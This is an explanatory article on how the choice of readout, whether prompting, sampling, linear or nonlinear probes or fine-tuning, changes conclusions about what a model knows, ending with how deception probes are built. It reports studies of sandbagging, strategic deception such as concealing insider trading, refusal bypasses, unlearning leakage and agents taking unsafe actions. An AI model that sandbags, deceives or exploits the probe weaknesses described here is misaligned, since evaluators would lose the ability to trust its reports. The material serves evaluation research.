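# How the choice of readout changes conclusions about what safety-relevant information a model holds

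## Readouts, and what each can show

A readout is any procedure that uses a language model's weights, internal activations or outputs to reach a conclusion about what the model represents or knows. Safety assessors depend on readouts because they cannot directly see much of what they want to know, such as whether a model represents a statement as a lie, recognises a test, or still holds dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. An assessor can grade the model's answers to questions, train a small classifier on its activations, or train the model a little further and test it again.

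These procedures can disagree about the same model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a task in which the prompt lists pairs of words, adds distracting text and then asks for the partner of one word. On the trials where the open model gpt-oss-20b named the wrong partner, a classifier trained on its internal state picked the right one 73% of the time. It would go beyond the evidence to conclude from the wrong answers that the model had lost the pair, or from the classifier's success that it had kept it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the study of neural networks with the longer history of neuroscience, and puts the principle that conclusions depend on measurement ahead of all its others.

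A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of that token and the ones before it. The vectors the model computes in this process are called activations. A model with 32 layers yields 3,200 of them for a 100-token prompt, and anyone who builds a classifier on activations has to choose which to use. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The weights are the numbers set by training, and unlike activations, they stay the same from prompt to prompt.

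### Four readouts

Behavioural elicitation means trying to bring out knowledge or ability through prompts, worked examples and repeated sampling. The model's weights stay fixed, although an evaluator may run an automated search for the best prompt. The evaluator needs questions with known answers, mostly to grade the output.

A linear probe is a classifier that makes predictions from a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives its form as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, W and b are the numbers that the researcher fits, and g converts the weighted sum into a prediction such as a probability. The researcher does not change the model itself. For a yes-or-no property and a vector of 4,000 numbers, the researcher fits only 4,001 numbers, but needs prompts already labelled, say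 as honest or deceptive, and a separate labelled set for testing. The number of labels affects the result, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) models probe error as a function of both that number and the size of the monitored model.

A nonlinear probe also works on a frozen model, but it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used small neural networks with several layers to look for grammar in BERT, an early language model. They trained 50 versions for each estimate and kept the best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) surveys other designs that add an attention mechanism so that the probe can give some tokens more weight than others. Nonlinear probes need the same kind of labels as linear probes, but a probe with more parameters usually needs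 more labels.

In a fine-tuning readout, the evaluator changes the model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples, then tests what the new version can do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, did this to models whose biology knowledge they had tried to remove, using at most 128 examples and 16 update steps. In the runs meant to restore that knowledge, they trained on biology papers with no answers attached, so they used labelled questions only in the test.

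### Scoring a detector

A probe outputs a score, which becomes a verdict once someone sets a threshold. Suppose a probe scores ten answers, two lies and eight honest ones. The lies score 0.9 and 0.6. The honest answers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. There are 16 ways to pair a lie with an honest answer here, and the lie scores higher in all but one (the lie at 0.6 and the honest answer at 0.8). The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

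The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags at a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.45 catches both lies and flags two of the eight honest answers, for a false-positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.85 flags no honest answers but misses one of the lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives cleared. It is 87.5% at the lower threshold and 75% at the higher one. Plain accuracy reverses that ranking, with 80% at the lower threshold and 90% at the higher one. A detector that never flagged anything would also have a plain accuracy of 80%.

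In practice, a probe that ranks prompts well can still misclassify many of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to its successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

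### Five claims that get run together

"The model represents X" can mean any of the following:

- The information is present: the activations differ in some way that depends on X, however hard that difference would be to extract.
- It is decodable: a stated kind of probe recovers X from the activations.
- It is used: changing the information about X inside the model would change what the model does.
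- It is expressed: X shows up in the model's output.
- It is recoverable after training: a fine-tuned version of the model shows it.

In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) formalize the claims about presence, decodability and use as part of an audit of a benchmark for guessing drones' intentions from video. Presence, which they call encoding, depends only on the representation and X. Decodability depends on the representation, a family of probes and an error tolerance. Use is a property of the classifying model, and it holds if forcing X to take one value instead of another changes the distribution of the model's outputs.

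They also prove that information can be present without being decodable, and decodable without being used, with constructions small enough to check by hand. In the first, M is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the representation stores only M², which preserves the size of M but not its sign. No probe can recover M, because any function of M² must make the same guess for M and −M. The best guess is therefore always zero, with an average squared error of 1, the same as without the representation. In the second, the representation stores M and an unrelated number Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can recover M exactly, but changing M never changes the output.

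In trained networks too, a probe can recover information from directions that barely affect behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Linear probes recovered how deeply each bracket was nested, even on inputs unlike the training data, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, under which something counts as a representation only if the model uses it, so a probe result alone can't establish that a model represents something.

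When a model fails to express an answer it holds, the information may have been lost before the output scores were computed, or discarded when the answer was chosen from those scores. The 73% result for gpt-oss-20b looks like the first case, but a counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows that it could be the second. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives candidate 0 a score of 0, and gives candidate 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when it is wrong, so candidate 0 always wins. A probe on the activations would be correct on each of the model's errors, but so would anyone who looked at the raw scores, because candidate 1's score reveals the right answer. The information reached the output layer and was discarded by the rule of taking the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a late checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model.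 A decoder trained on the final activations got 14.0% of the model's errors right, and one trained on the output scores got 18.1%, so they detected no advantage for the activations. With only 20 training examples per class, this is weak evidence that nothing was lost, but it is enough to show that we can't conclude the output layer dropped the information just because a probe beats the model's answer.

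*Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case of the gap between internal knowledge and output. The model knows an answer perfectly by the study's internal measure, but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling.

Recoverability after training is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the model's behaviour before fine-tuning may look identical in both cases.

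The table shows which claims each readout can support. An extra row covers interventions on activations, because none of the four readouts above tests whether the model uses the information.

| Readout | Claim it bears on | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural elicitation | Expressed | The model can produce the answer under these prompts, if it beats guessing | These prompts failed; others might succeed |
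| Linear probe | Decodable, and therefore present | A weighted sum of these activations predicts the label on data like the test data | No such weighted sum turned up at this layer with this many labels |
| Nonlinear probe | Decodable by a richer family, and therefore present | The label can be computed from these activations; the probe may have done much of the computing | Rules out more forms of storage than a linear failure does, given enough labels |
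| Fine-tuning | Recoverable after training | The trained model has the ability, whether latent before or newly taught | This kind and amount of training did not produce it |
| Intervention on activations | Used | The output depends on what the intervention changed | This change did not matter; the model may hold the information elsewhere |

For every readout, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Che and colleagues say that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. In their experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of 65 models. For interventions, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when a researcher disables one part of a network, later parts can partly compensate, which makes the disabled part look less important than it is.

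Su and Zhang distinguish three possible reasons why a probe finds nothing. The activations may not contain the signal, this type of probe may be unable to extract it, or there may be too few examples to detect it. In their own audit, the sample was too small to reliably detect a correlation below 0.599, a limit they checked by planting artificial signals of known strength in the data. The largest positive correlation they found between the output of their multi-feature probes and a drone's speed towards or away from the camera was 0.080, which leaves open everything from no signal to a fairly strong one.

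### Why presence is a weak claim

Entropy, H(Y), is the average uncertainty about a label Y, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which seeing X lowers that uncertainty for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase mutual information, so I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function f. Once the weights are fixed, a model's activations are a function of its input, so they carry no more information about any label than the input text does.

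Pimentel and colleagues added that activations also carry no less information than the sentence, provided no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations. They concluded that a perfect probe for grammar would reveal facts about the language but none about BERT.

They had to assume that the map from prompts to activations is one-to-one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the standard design of language model. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and the network's components are smooth, then with probability one different prompts give different activations at the last token. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same starting vector or rounding the numbers to low precision. Billions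 of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. The result covers only the text up to the token in question, because later tokens do not affect earlier activations.

The theorem holds before training as well as after, so the activations of a network with random weights keep everything the prompt reveals about whether a statement is false or whether a conversation is a test. The presence of this information therefore doesn't distinguish that network from one that has learned what a lie is. An unrestricted probe would succeed on both, because it could reconstruct the text and work out the answer from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the difficulty of reconstruction as computational, since the activations determine the input uniquely but it still has to be found efficiently.

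Real probes fall well short of the ideal. BERT's activations determine the word they stand for, so they carry at least as much information about its part of speech as the word alone does. Yet when Pimentel and colleagues compared their multi-layer probe on BERT with the same kind of probe on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, BERT scored lower in six of eleven languages. Perfect probes could not produce this result, which they attribute to limited training data. A real probe therefore measures something other than mutual information.

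### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reasoner with a limited one. Choose a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, where the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach when it sees nothing. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

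I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information, and the data-processing inequality no longer applies. The standard example is an encrypted message. The ciphertext and its decryption have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader with only ordinary language skills learns almost nothing from the ciphertext. A network's layers can act like decryption, which is why a property may be hard to read from the words of a prompt but easy to read halfway through the model.

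Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* that ordinary probing already estimates this quantity. V is the type of probe, training searches V for its best member, and the loss on fresh data estimates H_V(Y|X). They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property. They disagree with Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. The recommendation is sound for that goal, but the theorem about one-to-one maps makes the goal uninteresting.

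Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct V. For safety work, the choice can often follow from who or what needs to read the information. A developer who plans to run a linear monitor should care about linear usable information, even if a larger network could extract more. If the concern is what the model's own later layers could extract, a linear family is probably too poor. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove grows with the complexity of V and shrinks with the number of labelled examples, so a richer family needs more examples to keep the same bound. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of extraction directly, as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has only the representations.

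Two readouts of the same layer can lead to very different conclusions about what training did. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much better a linear probe predicted the next token of a reference text from a model's activations than a baseline that used only token frequencies. They then replaced the probe with the model's own output map, the fixed matrix that turns activations into token scores. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reconstructing texts, the score through the output map fell by as much as 0.83 nats (about 1.2 bits) in later layers. Across all the training methods they tried, the change in the linear probe's score stayed between −0.10 and +0.05. Someone using only the probe would conclude that training had barely changed the information. Dai, Hu and colleagues call the output-map score "used information", but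 it involves no intervention, and in the terms above it measures how ready a layer's information is to be expressed.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of readout family. Hewitt and colleagues looked for part-of-speech information in the layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. When they subtracted the score of a probe on plain word vectors, the information appeared to decay in later layers. When they instead gave both probes the word vectors, so that the activations only had to add what the word itself did not supply, the added information persisted much deeper into the network. Safety probes need a similar baseline because they might be reacting to alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares its probes with a baseline that uses the words of the prompt. The probes have a clear advantage on prompts built to defeat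 keyword matching, but much of it disappears on an independent set.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

In a toy case, two probes can give opposite results on the same activations. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, and suppose a model stores them along separate directions, so a linear probe can recover either one perfectly. The label Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. Y is 1 half the time, so the uncertainty about Y before seeing the activations is 1 bit.

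A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c for each case and converts it into a probability that Y = 1. A two-layer network can compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), then combine them as h₁ − 2h₂.

| a | b | Y | Linear score | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | 0 |

The linear scores of the two rows with Y = 1 sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two rows with Y = 0. The average score is therefore the same in both classes, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around that average cannot reduce the loss. The best linear probe therefore gives every case a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit. Hence H_V(Y|X) = 1, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

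The last column of the table equals Y in every row. The network's output layer can subtract one half and multiply by larger and larger numbers, which drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and the loss towards zero. So H_V(Y|X) = 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. The activations are the same in both calculations, so the extra bit comes from the network, which computed the exclusive-or from two stored bits. The model itself may never have computed it.

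The choice of metric can make even this case unclear. Every linear score here has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But someone who flags all cases with a + b above 0.5 gets three of the four rows right and can report a balanced accuracy of 75%, even though this family of probes has no usable information about the label.

Real language models are messier than the toy example. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments intended to refute the idea that linear probes can recover exclusive-ors which a model has no obvious reason to compute. The experiments confirmed it instead. One explanation from the discussion is interference. A model packs many computations into the same neurons, so how strongly it stores a depends slightly on b, and a weighted sum over thousands of activations can pick up that dependence. If that is right,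 even a linear probe can succeed on a by-product that the model does not use.

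## Prompting and sampling: what a failure to answer proves

Behavioural elicitation is usually the first readout an assessor tries. It works on commercial models because it needs no access to activations or weights, and it is fairly cheap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a full test of one frontier model on 2,150 facts at about $500. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. It may result from the assessor's choices of wording, answer format, worked examples, number of samples and scoring method, or the model may be refusing or sandbagging (performing below its true ability).

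### The same questions, scored differently

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small open models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Anyone who saw only its answers would conclude that it couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

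The scores behind those answers still contained information about validity. The model's output score for YES was always higher than its score for NO, which is why it always answered YES, but the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the cutoff of zero with one fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mostly because it shifted the differences to centre on zero while largely preserving their order.

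| Readout of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated answer | 50.0% |
| YES-minus-NO score with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% |
| Generated answer after four worked examples | 81.4% |
| Linear probe | 89.8% |
| Generated answer after extended reasoning | 90.2% |

The last row is weaker evidence about what the model held before it began reasoning, because reasoning gives the model more computation to work out the answer.

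The answer format can also hide an ability. Qwen3-8B got 84.8% when it wrote freely, compared with 93.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. But 113 of Qwen3-8B's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and when the researchers restricted it to those two words, it got 94.3%. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's scores fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. Chance is 0.5, so the model was separating the cases almost perfectly but attaching the wrong letters to them.

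Wording seems to matter less when the question asks for a fact. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, with eight samples per question. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually gave it in response to at least one of two prompts that began with the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it, two wordings in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since succeeding on one of two prompts is an easier standard than succeeding on all four questions.

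Rewording the question made no significant difference in any of 104 tests, but the question's direction mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to recognise the answer. Letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt did much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it raised gpt-oss-20b's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. An assessor with a limited budget would probably learn more from changing the context, the format or the amount of reasoning than from trying ten more paraphrases.

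### How many failures are enough?

If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample has a 1% chance of containing the answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 47% with 64 samples and reaches 95% with 299.

The same formula gives a limit on p, the success rate, when every sample fails. The probability that n independent samples all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this result, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The upper bound is about 4.7% after 64 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. At a rate of 0.3%, a model asked the question a million times would still answer correctly about 3,000 times.

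Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them to check how thoroughly the trial looked for them. With language models, that thoroughness depends on the grader. In the data for *Inside-Out*, the study of hidden knowledge from the previous section, exact text matching recognized only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, because it missed other ways of writing the same name. If a grader recognizes only a fifth of the correct answers, the upper bound on the model's success rate rises from 3/n to 15/n.

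The trials also have to be independent. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, 64 runs normally produce the same text and count as one trial. The bound applies only to one prompt and one set of sampling settings. If the model fails because it is refusing or sandbagging, more samples of the same prompt may just repeat the failure.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned repeated sampling into a measure for unlearning (training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model). Each response gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the removed answer it reveals. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k responses:

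leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

If the scores are simply 0 or 1, this is the chance of at least one leak. One could estimate it by drawing k responses and taking the maximum, but the result would be noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 responses, count the number c that leak, and calculate the chance that a random k of the 200 include a leak:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 leaks in 200 responses, the estimate for k = 64 is 54%. This is higher than the 47% above because the calculation draws without replacement from one batch. The estimates average 47% over many batches from a model with a true leak rate of 1%.

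They used the measure to argue that almost all existing unlearning methods fail, and that tests with greedy decoding had hidden this. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, a model unlearned with a common method called NPO scored 0.206 with one response and 0.745 with 128. But their own control weakens the argument, because a model trained without the biographies in question also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622. Its score must reflect lucky guesses, clues in the questions or lenient grading. Only the difference of 0.123 between the two models at 128 responses is evidence of leftover knowledge, and another unlearned model scored below the control. An assessor who samples many times needs a baseline from a model that never learned the material, with the same number of samples.

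The control also shows why an average success rate can't go into the formula at the start of this section. If the model had a 16.9% chance of success on every question, 16 responses would include at least one success about 95% of the time, but the measured figure was 44.7%. Some questions are easy and others nearly impossible, so extra samples help less than the average suggests.

Sampling settings also change the result. Top-p limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with the number of responses, even with temperature, which controls randomness, set to 1.0. A test with settings like these is effectively much smaller than its sample count suggests.

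### Answers that 1,000 samples missed

*Inside-Out* compares large-scale sampling with a probe. It defines knowledge relative to a scoring method. Take a question with several plausible answers, and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K is much like AUROC, but computed within a single question. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal scorer, which can use the model's activations, gets a higher average K than every external scorer, which can use only output token probabilities. The difference must also be statistically significant.

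The study used three external scorers. One was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and another adjusted this probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal scorer was a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and answer.

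The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they drew 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and a separate model judged which answers were correct. They added the reference answer when none of the samples contained it, which happened for 64% of questions.

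One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. With the probe, Gemma therefore had perfect knowledge of the answer as measured by K, which depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so with a threshold of one half it would have rejected both correct answers as well as the incorrect ones.

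The probe's average K was higher than the best external scorer's for all three models and all four question types. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external scorer, and it accounts for Llama's small gap because it could often identify correct answers that Llama was unlikely to generate.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. The figure is still 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no sample was correct, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and K was 1.

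This limits what sampling can recover. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. More sampling would help with these questions only if the budget were enormous, but a different prompt might also help. Calderon and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right context would bring out.

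### Is a trained probe a fair rival?

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types. The external scorers had no training, the researchers did not optimise their prompts, and each question had only one wording. The probe's success is still good evidence that correctness is decodable. The training and test questions were about different facts, so a linear probe could hardly have learned from the training questions who wrote a particular book in the test questions. It mainly learned from the labels how the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers.

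The result is weaker evidence that the information is missing from the outputs, because the definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer and the experiment tried only three. A fairer comparison would use the same 2,000 questions to fit a small classifier on the three external scores, or to choose the best prompt and worked examples for P(True), and this might reduce the 40% gap.

The probe may also have learned what correct answers tend to look like, whatever the question. The study's filters removed repeated questions, but they don't appear to rule out the same record label being correct in both training and test, so a probe could gain a little by favouring labels that are often right. A baseline that sees only the text of the answer would test for this. In another setting, where Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such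 as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did for Qwen3-4B (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues.

In their yes-or-no task, Villuri and colleagues found that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output scores. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the YES-minus-NO score for the smallest model, but only 0.008 higher for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that hidden knowledge mostly reflects a badly placed cutoff. That explains why a model says YES to everything, but it can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, where K depends only on ranking, which moving the cutoff doesn't change. The output scores may well contain the result of checking a short argument but not an obscure fact the model recalls, such as the name of someone's spouse.

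### When the model declines to answer

A refusal is even weaker evidence of ignorance than a wrong answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three open chat models for numbers that the models often declined to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They then recorded the models' answers to prompts designed to get past the refusals. They also gave each model a neutral sentence stating only that a document described the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the recorded answers from the model's activations on that sentence.

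For the IQ of countries, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the models' answers was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, it was around 0.7 on most questions for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, and generally lower for the other two. The probes did much worse on political figures and made-up names.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Some of these probes worked on the chat models without adjustment, mostly for the questions on which the ordinary probes had also done well. For those questions at least, refusal training seems to have left the underlying representation largely in place.

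The labels in this study are the models' own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable answer, so the probes recovered the models' associations rather than facts about the world. The probes may not have detected those associations directly. If a model gives low numbers for poor countries, a probe could predict its answers from any activations that reflect national wealth. The researchers also asked the models which of two countries or occupations ranked higher, and for some questions the resulting order closely matched the probe's predictions. They take this as a sign that the model uses the information. But the comparisons again required prompts that got past refusals, and a correlation between two readouts can't show that one depends on the other.

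An assessor should record refusals separately from wrong answers. If both count as failures, a model that has learned to refuse will look the same as one that never had the information.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

The choice of prompt can also reverse a comparison between models. For *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether company policy allows the upload, that makes the action safe or unsafe. The researchers presented each situation in three ways. In the first, the model had to give a verdict, to allow or block the action. In the second, it had to take the action or stop. In the third, it could continue the task with any available action.

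The score is how much the fact changed the response. For the verdict, it is the rate of blocking in the unsafe version minus the rate in the safe version. For the other two, it is the rate of taking the action in the safe version minus the rate in the unsafe version. A model that always responded correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the fact would score 0.

| Model | Verdict | Act or stop | Open choice |
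|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM ranked third when asked to judge unsafe actions, blocking 59.4% of them, but last when left to continue, taking 98.3% of them. Someone who saw only its actions might conclude that it couldn't recognise the danger, while its verdicts alone would make its behaviour seem much safer than it is.

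The ranking of particular dangers also changed with the response format. Chen and colleagues divided the facts into four types, which gave 24 combinations of model and type. Across these combinations, the rank correlation with verdicts was 0.817 for the act-or-stop format but only 0.470 for open choice.

A second experiment varied the prompt's framing and the available actions separately. Framing the moment as a decision checkpoint, instead of letting the task continue, raised the measured effect of the safety fact in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Changing the available actions had no consistent effect. When the task continued without a checkpoint, adding options beyond "act or stop" raised Mistral's score from 19.9 to 38.2 and cut DeepSeek's from 42.1 to 9.7, even though the models almost never chose the added options. No single correction can therefore convert scores from one format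 to another.

Some of the pairs may be flawed. Two people checked 120, and both approved 105 on every criterion. Flawed pairs could lower all the scores somewhat, but they would not explain a fall from 58.8 to 1.7 on the same pairs. The experiment also records only the model's first response, so it doesn't measure behaviour over a whole task. To support a claim about how an agent will act, an assessor has to test the agent with the framing and available actions it will have in use.

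## Linear probes for deception: how training labels and thresholds decide the verdict

A model's answers are unreliable evidence of whether it is lying. A linear probe instead scores the activations behind an answer. Building one requires choosing training examples, a layer, which tokens to read, a fitting method and a score threshold for flagging deception. Changing either the training examples or the threshold can reverse the verdict on the same model.

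The standard design for deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Several teams have since rebuilt it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors used it, with a few changes, to look for sandbagging.

### Building a deception probe

Each pair of training examples has the same true statement as the model's reply, but one prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "The blue whale is the". The researchers supply this text, so the model never lies during training. They also discard the last five tokens of the reply, because up to that point the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe learns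 to predict which instruction the model received, and the researchers hope that the activations differ because the model intends to deceive in only one case.

The next choice is which layer to probe. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the design on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, using 306 facts. They trained a simple probe at every layer and chose layer 12, the earliest with the highest AUROC on training pairs held back from the fit. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the test hardly distinguished between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used layer 22 of 80 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Their probe scores each token in a reply and averages the scores.

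There are two common ways to fit the weights. The simpler one subtracts the average activations under the honest instruction, μ⁻, from the average under the deceptive instruction, μ⁺. The score of an activation vector x is then

score(x) = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) · x

Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Unlike a difference of means, it can give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the labels.

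To set the threshold, the researchers run the probe on harmless replies and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. Finally, they test the probe on lies unlike anything in the training data. The test cases included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately failing safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the original results as AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In a passage Jayabahu quotes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probe responds partly to whether a scenario involves deception at all, not only to whether the reply is deceptive.

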